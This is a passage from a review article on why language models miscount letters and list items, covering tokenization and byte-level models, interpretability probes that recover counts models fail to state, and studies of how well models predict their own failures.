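Byte input alone does not make a model good at manipulating letters. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level model converted from an existing subword model. The subword model originally scored 56.9 percent on CUTE. After further training on a mixture that included some CUTE-style tasks, the subword version scored 72.9 percent and the byte version 78.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from the training. *Bolmo* also reports that byte-level models did not learn these skills in a short training run without such tasks. The byte-level model in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) spelled words better than its subword counterpart (97.3 against 91.5 percent), but it inserted letters correctly only 7.8 percent of the time and swapped them correctly only 1.9 percent of the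 time.

The model's internal design matters too. To save computation, many byte-level models combine bytes into word-sized units for most of their processing. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) compared such designs in small 12-layer models. After further training on CUTE tasks alone, a model that worked on bytes throughout scored 94.0 percent and a subword model scored 35.5 percent. A model that worked on whole words in ten of its layers scored zero. The score rose to 64.0 percent when those ten layers could still compare individual bytes through attention, the step that combines information from different positions in the text.

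The table compares CUTE scores for subword and byte models that had the same or similar training.

| Comparison | Subword | Byte |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 200 million parameters | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 80.8% | 99.9% |
| Edman and Fraser, 24 layers, further training on CUTE tasks only | 46.4% | 97.5% |
| Edman and Fraser, 24 layers, further training with 1 percent CUTE tasks | 33.1% | 55.8% |
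| *Bolmo*, converted model | 72.9% | 78.6% |

*EXECUTE* (2025) extends CUTE to other languages. Edman and Fraser report that some subword models scored near 100 percent on it in Amharic, despite having seen almost no Amharic in training. They suggest this is probably because the tokenizers have no merged tokens for the Amharic script, so the models process it byte by byte. Nobody has isolated this cause, but it would explain why a model can edit letters better in Amharic than in English.

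Byte-level input may also help with damaged text. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. The byte-level model was among the least affected by typing errors and other changes to the text, even though it had seen far less text than most of the others, because every model trained on the same number of tokens and a byte holds less text than a subword.

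Together, the experiments indicate that tokenization is one cause of weak letter skills, but not the only one. A byte model can learn to edit letters almost perfectly where a similar subword model cannot. It still needs training on such tasks and enough byte-level processing, and long counts may remain difficult for other reasons.

### One word, several token sequences

Different tokens can also spell the same word. A model can write a word with tokens other than the ones the tokenizer would choose. For example, it can produce "unbelievable" as one token or as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Many words also have two separate tokens, one with a space in front and one without.

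Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for errors caused by these duplicates. They put brackets around 5 percent of the content words in news articles and told models to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, models sometimes returned the same word written with different tokens. They call this a "phantom edit" and argue that the model mistakes a change of tokens for a change of word. They sorted phantom edits into eight types, including shifted spaces, split acronyms and detached plural endings. In Gemma3-4B, 72 percent of phantom edits replaced a single token with another, mostly because of a space.

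When the researchers blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, the rate of phantom edits dropped to between 0 and 5 percent, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. So the models could often find a real replacement. But blocking the tokens that spell the old word would reduce phantom edits whatever their cause.

The experiment does not establish that the models believed they had changed the word. A model that only copied the word could also produce a different token if it added or dropped a bracket, because the character before the word would change. Asking each model whether the word had changed would test the claim more directly.

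Zheng and colleagues came closer to such a test. They showed Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a word, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but cut into unusual tokens, and asked which contained the misspelling. Both the model trained to follow instructions and the one without that training scored close to chance, at 55.8 and 48.2 percent respectively. Yet both could repeat words with unusual tokens correctly at least 90 percent of the time, so they could recognise a word without being able to tell whether its spelling was wrong. A user who sees only the text could not tell why the model reported a spelling mistake.

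### Tokens a model has barely seen

The most complete gaps involve tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary that hardly ever appear in the model's training text. This can happen because developers often build the tokenizer from a different collection of text. For example, a username that is common in the tokenizer's data may get its own token and then never appear in the model's data. Merging can also leave fragments that rarely occur alone, such as "TheNitrome" from the username "TheNitromeFan". People call these rare tokens "glitch tokens" because a prompt containing one can make a model produce garbled or invented text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

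Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens automatically. Training adjusts a token's input embedding when that token appears in the data, so the embedding of an unused token usually stays small or shrinks towards zero. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, they calculated 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between a token's embedding and the average embedding of tokens known to be unused. A value near 0 suggests that the token is also unused.

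They then tested the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. If the model gave a token less than a 1 percent chance under every prompt, they counted it as under-trained. Such tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

Models that share a tokenizer can differ in which tokens are under-trained because their training data differ. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer and had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 7B uses essentially the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 178. GPT-J 6B and GPT-2 also share a tokenizer, but the token for "SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J 6B and was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2.

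A model has almost no way to learn the spelling of a token that never appears in its training data. Putting spaces between the letters, however, would split the same string into tokens that do appear there. Land and Bartolo's test measures whether a model can produce a token, so it cannot show whether a model that fails can recognise the failure.

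## What models hold internally but do not say

A user who sees a wrong letter count can't tell whether the model lacked information about the letters or had it and didn't use it. Researchers try to find out which by reading and changing the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Several 2026 studies recovered the correct count from inside models that gave a wrong one. Some of these results are weaker than they look, because a probe can often estimate a count from easier cues, such as word length.

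### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer. In a typical layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the output head uses the activations at the end of the prompt to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. In these experiments the highest-scoring token is usually the model's answer.

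To build a linear probe for the number of r's in a word, a researcher runs many words through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits one set of weights for each possible count, without changing the model. Multiplying a new word's activations by these weights gives each count a score, and the count with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The researcher then checks the predictions on words not used for fitting.

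The logit lens requires no fitting. The researcher feeds a middle layer's activations directly into the output head, skipping the remaining layers, and reads off a provisional answer. Doing this at every layer shows where the answer changes. A meaningless reading does not prove that information is absent, because the layer may hold it in a form the output head cannot use.

Activation patching tests whether activations at a particular place in a model affect its answer. The researcher runs two prompts, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and the same prompt with "ada", and saves the activations from the first. The researcher then reruns the "ada" prompt, replacing the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "1", that place carries information that affects the answer. Suppose "1" leads competing answers by 2 points in the "apple" prompt and trails them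 by 1 point in the "ada" prompt. If patching gives "1" a lead of 0.5 points, it has restored (0.5 + 1) / (2 + 1), or half, of the difference. In ablation, a cruder method, the researcher deletes a component's output and observes what changes.

### How spelling gets into a model

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained classifiers to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. For GPT-J, the best of the models they tested, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 93.7. F1 penalises both missed letters and false alarms. The same classifiers scored 48.4 when given random numbers instead of embeddings, close to the score of about 50 expected from guessing.

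Grammar is one of two proposed ways a model could learn about letters it never receives. About 12 percent of American English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a model that learns which tokens behave like adverbs also learns which tokens are likely to contain a y. Grammar explains only a small part of what models know about letters, because classifiers given only grammatical information scored between 52 and 61.

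The other is that the tokenizer can split the same word in different ways. GPT's tokenizer turns "dictionary" into one token after a space, into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word, with its variants and misspellings, appears in over 200 tokenized forms in a large body of text. A model that has learned the letters of each piece can match these forms without memorising every pair. To test this, they trained simple word-embedding models on text in which they had split some words at random. Splitting 5 percent of the words raised the score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3.

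The tokenizer's rules also give models information about letters. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) describes models trained with an artificial tokenizer that cuts words every three letters. On a test of letter knowledge, these models scored 50.1 percent for tokens at the start of a word, which is chance level. They scored 80.3 percent for tokens later in a word, because the letters before a token restrict which ones can follow. When the tokenizer used the merge rules of byte-pair encoding instead, models scored 75.3 percent even for tokens at the start of a word.

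Spelling a token requires knowing more than whether it contains a given letter. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on spelling out single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 percent of them perfectly, and Amber, the weakest, 58.9 percent. But the models' embeddings mostly encoded only the first letter. In three of the models, a classifier could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell with each later letter.

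Hiraoka and Inui then looked for the later letters in the activations just before the model had to write them. After "token: t o", for example, the classifier had to predict k. Its accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped, and then jumped at what they call a "breakthrough" layer, about 45 percent of the way through Llama 3 8B. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled was strongest at the same layer. High accuracy near the last layer is expected because by then the activations largely determine the next letter. The breakthrough is more informative because it suggests that a model has to work out most letters each time it needs them. A model that spells a word runs through all its layers again for each letter, but a model that must state a count immediately has to recover and add up the letters in a single pass.

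### A correct count behind a wrong answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Datta and colleagues, examined that harder case in 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to give the number of times a letter occurs in a word as their next token. The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among words with one, two and three occurrences, so guessing gives 33 percent. The base models scored close to that, and instruction tuning raised the score only to around 40 percent.

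The probes did much better. For each letter, Datta and colleagues fitted a probe on up to 1,000 words per count and tested it on words it had not seen. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time in most layers of every model, and they could also recover the count when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy exceeded 90 percent in the early layers for letters within a single token and stayed above 80 percent for whole words, but fell below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, the position the output head uses to produce the answer.

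They then used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, and tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to that gap.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

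Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct answer. But every prompt in this analysis ended in a wrong answer, so the wrong answer had to become more likely than the correct one at some point in the model. The gap between the two also widens when a component raises the wrong answer without lowering the correct one. Patching gave only modest support for suppression. One attention head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely, by 10 to 15 percent on the restoration measure, but no single head clearly carried letter information to the answer. The study did not test whether changing the late components would correct the counts.

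The paper found the same pattern in the 7 to 9 billion parameter models as in the smaller ones, and suggests that the failure is structural. That conclusion goes too far, since GPT-4o also receives subword tokens and did far better on CharBench without writing the letters out first.

### Ten apples

Subword tokenization hides letters from a model, so letter counting can't cleanly separate a readout failure from an input failure. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) used a task in which nothing is hidden, because each item to be counted is one token. Five small models counted the word "apple" in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14.

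In Llama-3.2-1B, linear probes predicted the number of apples almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) at every layer after the embedding. The table uses the logit lens to show where the 8 came from. It lists the highest-ranked number at three points in each of the model's last six layers, out of 16.

| Layer | Entering the layer | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
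| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | **8** |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The top-ranked token was not a number until layer 13, where it became "12". The MLP in layer 14, 87.5 percent of the way through the model, changed it to "8", which became the answer. In the other two failing models, the blocks that settled the wrong answer were 86 and 93 percent of the way through.

Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correct count. The table shows that it writes the wrong answer, but the number it replaces, 12, is also wrong and was the same for every list length tested. The correct answer, 10, was among the five highest-ranked tokens from layer 14 onwards but never ranked first. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number entering the last overwriting block was the correct 10, but it was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 apples.

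Removing the block did not produce the right answer in Llama-3.2-1B at any of six list lengths, which suggests that the block is not the only obstacle. The model still answered 8 for 10 apples, and it answered 16 for 12. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output for lists of ten different words. The model then gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 apples, but not for 10, 12 or 15.

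The probes may also have detected only the length of the prompt. Venkatesh fitted them to just 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and every extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so detecting length alone would have worked just as well.

The models' answers are better evidence that the input was not the problem. Llama-3.2-3B answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the ten apples. With commas, it also answered 9 when a banana replaced one apple, so it was not just favouring 10. But Llama-3.2-1B failed with every separator.

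### The same mistake from different causes

Larger models miscount lists too, in different ways. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. When the length was odd, some Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number. Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of 10 common words correctly every time, but lists of 11 only 5 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B usually undercounted, and OLMo 2 32B repeatedly gave the same few mid-sized numbers.

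Tokenization does not explain these errors. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. When a model miscounted a list of common words, a linear probe still recovered the true length 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a probe fitted to shuffled labels. But the probe had not found a general counter: after fitting on lists of 3 to 10 items, it never gave the right length for a longer list, and its predictions levelled off just below 10.

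Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether models that make the same mistake do so for the same reason. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP corrected 20 percent of the odd-length errors in Qwen 32B and 25 percent in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 27B. In a wider test on one of the Qwen models, this change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. When asked to list the items before counting, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B counted nearly every list correctly.

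*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a geometric reason why a model's internal count might not affect its answer. The output head scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's row of weights and the final activations. Suppose the activations are *b* + *cv*, where *c* is the count, *v* is the direction that represents it, and *b* is the part that does not depend on the count. A digit with row *w* then scores *w·b* + *c*(*w·v*). If *w* and *v* are perpendicular, *w·v* is zero and the count has no effect on the score.

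In models that had to count the animals in a passage, Garcia found that the directions for the count and the digits were within two degrees of perpendicular. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always this close to perpendicular, and Garcia says the angles are indistinguishable from random. Training seems to have left the count and the digits unconnected, rather than creating a special barrier between them.

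Garcia then tried to connect them in Qwen3-8B. Retraining only the nine digit rows raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose among nine digits, but the model scored zero when it could write freely. Retraining the rows amounts to fitting a linear probe to the activations that feed the output head, so the gain shows that those activations contained usable information about the count. Adapting some of the attention weights gave 83.1 percent accuracy in free writing across several tasks. That result is harder to interpret, because training 7.67 million parameters could have improved the model's counting as well as its ability to output an existing count.

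### Information a model does not use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some last-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations flipped the answer even though probes found little information about the count.

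Models can learn to use such information during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small model learning where to break lines of text, deleting the directions that represent the character count had no effect early on, but the task depended on them more and more as training continued. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses character counts to break lines in fixed-width text, adding up the lengths of its tokens to track how many characters the current line contains. They acknowledge on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that their early probes targeted quantities the model did not represent cleanly, so a failed probe can mean that the researcher looked for the wrong thing.

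Even when a probe is right and the model is wrong, the information may have reached the model's output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when the correct answer is 1. The model therefore always answers 0, even though the score of answer 1 depends on which answer is correct. Adding 1.5 to that score would correct every mistake. A model that answers "1" to every letter-counting question could have the same kind of bias.

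### Probes that guess from word length

Datta and colleagues fitted their probes on one set of words and tested them on another, and argued that the probes therefore could not have memorised the answers. But a probe can also learn a rule that works on new words. For example, words with three s's tend to be long, so a probe that detects only length will predict the number of s's better than chance.

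*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts matter in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It compared each probe with predictors given only simple facts about the word and the question, such as the word's length, its set of letters and the letter to count. In the first version of the counting task, the probe beat these predictors in only 2 of the 16 models. Predicting from word length alone gave the right count 44 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for always choosing the most common answer.

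Balancing the word lengths left two other shortcuts. About half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about the letter e, so the letter itself was a clue, and a word with no repeated letters ruled out any answer above 1. After Acharya and colleagues removed these shortcuts too, the probe beat the simple predictors in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points. The probe was also more accurate than the models' own answers by about 10 to 15 points, in both small and large models. Part of that gap may be because the probe was trained on hundreds of labelled words, while the models were given three examples.

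Acharya also measured what models represent about a word's letters when no one has asked about them. The words were placed in a neutral sentence, and in all 16 models a probe identified a word's first, last and most frequent letter better than the simple predictors did. Most of this information was already in the embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui, however, had found that linear probes could not read letters from embeddings. This difference may be partly because Acharya's test words could end in the same tokens as the words used to fit the probe.

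By contrast, the probe could not read word length from the word in the neutral sentence, but could read it at the end of the prompt when the prompt included a question about it. For several tasks, asking the question also added information in the late layers, and added more in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was harder to read at the end of the prompt than at the word itself, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it was easier. The loss that Datta and colleagues saw on the way to the answer may therefore be a weakness of smaller models.

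### Which failures come from the readout

Controlled classifiers and models that can spell words out provide good evidence that subword models learn a good deal about spelling. The evidence about letter counts is weaker. Most of the small models tested hold some information about the count that their answers do not reflect, but the gap is probably much smaller than the one between 80 and 33 percent. The claim that a late block suppresses a finished, correct answer has the least support, because removing the block often fails to produce that answer. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and most of these tests made them answer without reasoning first.

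Of the three questions about a miscounted word, this work best answers whether a model can hold information it does not use. It can, so some apparent blind spots are failures of readout. The clearest cases involve lists, where every item is visible to the model and listing the items first makes the count nearly perfect. Letter counting seems to combine two problems: subword tokens make the letters harder to recover, and the model then fails to use some of what it recovers. This explains how spelling a word out can help even though the tokenizer stays the same.

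The probes do not show whether a model can detect its own errors. If a probe reads 3 while the model answers 2, the researcher can see the mistake, but only by comparing the two from outside. The disconnection model of anosognosia requires information about the failure itself, which a letter count does not provide. Testing the disconnection model would require a probe that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, rather than one that reads counts.

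## Whether models can predict their own failures

Researchers test whether models can tell when their own answers are wrong by asking them how likely they are to succeed, or by offering them a choice that should depend on that likelihood, and then comparing the responses with what the models get right. Most models overestimate their success rate but still report somewhat higher confidence on tasks they get right than on tasks they get wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding, trivia and arithmetic, not from tasks about the letters in words.

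### Overconfidence and discrimination

Suppose a model attempts *N* items and states a chance of success *p* for each. Let *y* be 1 for an item it gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong. Then:

overconfidence = (sum of all *p* − sum of all *y*) / *N*

Discrimination depends on the order of the confidence values, not on their average. The usual measure is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUROC. For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

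AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

The score is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example below, two hypothetical models each count the letters in ten words and get five right.

| | Confidence on the five right answers (%) | Confidence on the five wrong answers (%) | Overconfidence | AUROC |
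|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, 40, 50, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 50, 60, 60 | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Model B | 90, 96, 97, 98, 99 | 84, 86, 88, 92, 95 | 42.5 points | 0.92 |

Model A's average confidence matches its success rate exactly, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. Model B is far too confident, yet the right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of the 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A user who accepted Model B's answers only when its confidence was at least 96 percent would keep four right answers and no wrong ones, while no cut-off would help with Model A.

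AUROC also depends on the mix of questions in the test. If some are trivial and others nearly impossible, a model can score well just by giving lower confidence to longer questions.

### Confidence that does not transfer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to answers, not by what the models wrote about their confidence. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70 percent probability were right about 70 percent of the time. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened accuracy and calibration.

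In another experiment, models proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. Their judgements separated right answers from wrong ones, although the models tended to rate their own answers as too plausible and needed worked examples in the prompt to be well calibrated.

In a further experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the predictions still helped to separate the arithmetic and coding questions a model could answer from those it could not, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. A model that is well calibrated about facts can therefore be poorly calibrated about letter counting if its confidence training did not cover that kind of task. The researchers acknowledge that a model might learn how hard questions are in general rather than what it can answer itself. Comparisons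 with outside observers can test this possibility.

### Forecasts before a coding task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python tasks and give a written estimate of their chance of solving each in a single attempt. The researchers warned in the prompt that a failure after a positive forecast would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately from making the forecasts. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before forecasting.

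Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at these predictions, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models were still worse at predicting their failures than several Llama and GPT models.

### Learning from a record of failures

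In a second experiment, each model decided whether to accept each of nine coding contracts, presented one at a time. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it didn't, and a declined one earned nothing. The prompt included earlier contracts and their results, along with an instruction for the model to pay particular attention to its failures.

The model could solve half the tasks. If it accepts a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the others, its expected profit per contract offered is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. Accepting every contract therefore earns nothing on average, and so does accepting half of them at random. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract offered.

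By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. It already had some ability to do this, and it profited from that ability by accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. On average, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, however often they had failed.

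Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above some level and declined them otherwise, so the bad decisions came largely from overconfident forecasts.

GPT-4.1 had evidence of its failures but barely changed its estimate of its own ability, which resembles what the Cognitive Awareness Model of anosognosia predicts. However, GPT-4.1 had at most eight earlier results to learn from. The choice of tasks also made it easier than normal to predict which ones a model would solve, because Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, leaving out the borderline cases.

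### Updating during a long task

The third experiment used 499 software problems from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, and they estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting a solution. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem.

Most models did not get better at predicting their own failures as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they would not after submission than after the first call. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on problems they would go on to solve, which helped at first, but their confidence on the others gradually rose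 too. Reasoning models did no better than the rest, and some did worse.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Judging a performance afterwards

In principle, judging an attempt afterwards should be easier than predicting how it will go. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a game where players tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. The table gives average scores. Discrimination is calculated from the confidence players gave for each guess.

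| | Identified | Forecast before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4, 30 runs | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 runs | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |

ChatGPT-4 performed about as well as people, but it overestimated its score by much more after the game than before it. Gemini identified an average of fewer than one sketch out of 20, but afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. Its discrimination between correct and incorrect guesses was still close to that of people, which makes it a real example of the pattern in Model B. This discrimination estimate is uncertain because it rests on only about 28 correct guesses in 600.

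In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon article about the study, Bittel writes that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The paper's later trivia studies do not support such a clear divide. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 16.2 of 22 questions correctly and afterwards estimated 15.1, so it was underconfident. Both Sonnet and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated their scores more accurately after the test than before it, whereas people's estimates did not improve.

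Haiku is also a real example of the pattern in Model A. It answered 13.2 questions correctly and estimated 13.7, but its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. An evaluation that compared only these totals would have made Haiku look unusually self-aware.

### Choosing when to delegate

A model's statements about its confidence might reflect how people usually answer such questions. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting findings on model confidence to differences in method, including whether researchers ask a model for its confidence or infer it. Researchers who study anosognosia face the same choice, and some watch whether a patient starts a task with one hand or two.

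In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) inferred models' confidence from their choices in a game. A model either answered each question or passed it to a teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. The prompt showed how well the teammate had done on earlier questions. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

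Many models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured the link between answering a question in the game and having answered it correctly in an earlier test, controlling for cues such as topic and question length. The strongest link in any of 17 models was 0.3, where 1 is the maximum. It rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead of whether its earlier answer was correct. Newer models generally did better.

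The models also relied on misleading cues. Several passed on a larger share of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than either player would have alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

Some errors came from a general reluctance or eagerness to delegate. An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that GPT-4.1 answered too many questions itself, while Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many. The pattern was similar when models had no teammate and could skip questions instead.

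A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

### Calling a tool when it is needed

For letter counting, the equivalent of choosing a one-handed task is writing a short program instead of counting directly. No study covered here tested that choice, but two tested similar ones.

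In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and the option of a calculator. They first ran each model ten times on each problem without the calculator. If any of the ten answers was wrong, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. The rates below are calculated from their published counts.

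| Model | Called it when necessary | Called it when unnecessary | Wrong choices | Wrong choices if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |

Three of the models used the calculator more often when they needed it, but Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite. The overall rate of wrong choices is less informative, because needless and missed calls count equally. By that measure, three of the four models would have done better never to use the calculator.

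Cheng and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether it needed the calculator. When the probe controlled the decision on new problems, wrong choices fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that most errors arise between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it.

This probe comes closer to testing the disconnection model than a probe for letter counts does, because it predicts failure itself. But Cheng and colleagues treat the probe's output as what the model recognises, and they trained the probe to predict failure correctly. An accurate probe will therefore make the later step seem at fault, whether or not the model uses the information. The probe could also be detecting how long or complicated a sum is. It worked less well on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer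 clues to difficulty.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, including predicting what a piece of code will print and finding what a search pattern matches in a string. By default, the six models tested used tools too much. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Probes predicted which tasks a model would fail without tools, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 overall and at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty. Starting the response with a sentence chosen according to the probe's prediction, such as one saying that the model needed a tool, cut calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

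Models' statements about needing a tool can also differ from their behavior. When Sun and colleagues prompted models to reason about the need first, the two Llama models often wrote that they would use a tool but never produced a valid call. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent. The drop may reflect a formatting problem more than a failure of self-knowledge. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found more generally that models' assessments of whether they needed a tool did not consistently predict their calls or match their true need.

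Using a tool can also change a model's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study comparing Qwen2.5-3B's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. Training the model to search the web raised that confidence from 0.88 to 0.95 on one set of factual questions. Training it to run code lowered that confidence from 0.97 to a still very high 0.87 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

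### Monitoring and control across domains

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items covering six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of these areas, the models answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw their answer. The main measure is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate for right ones. A model that withdraws 50 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones scores 40 points.

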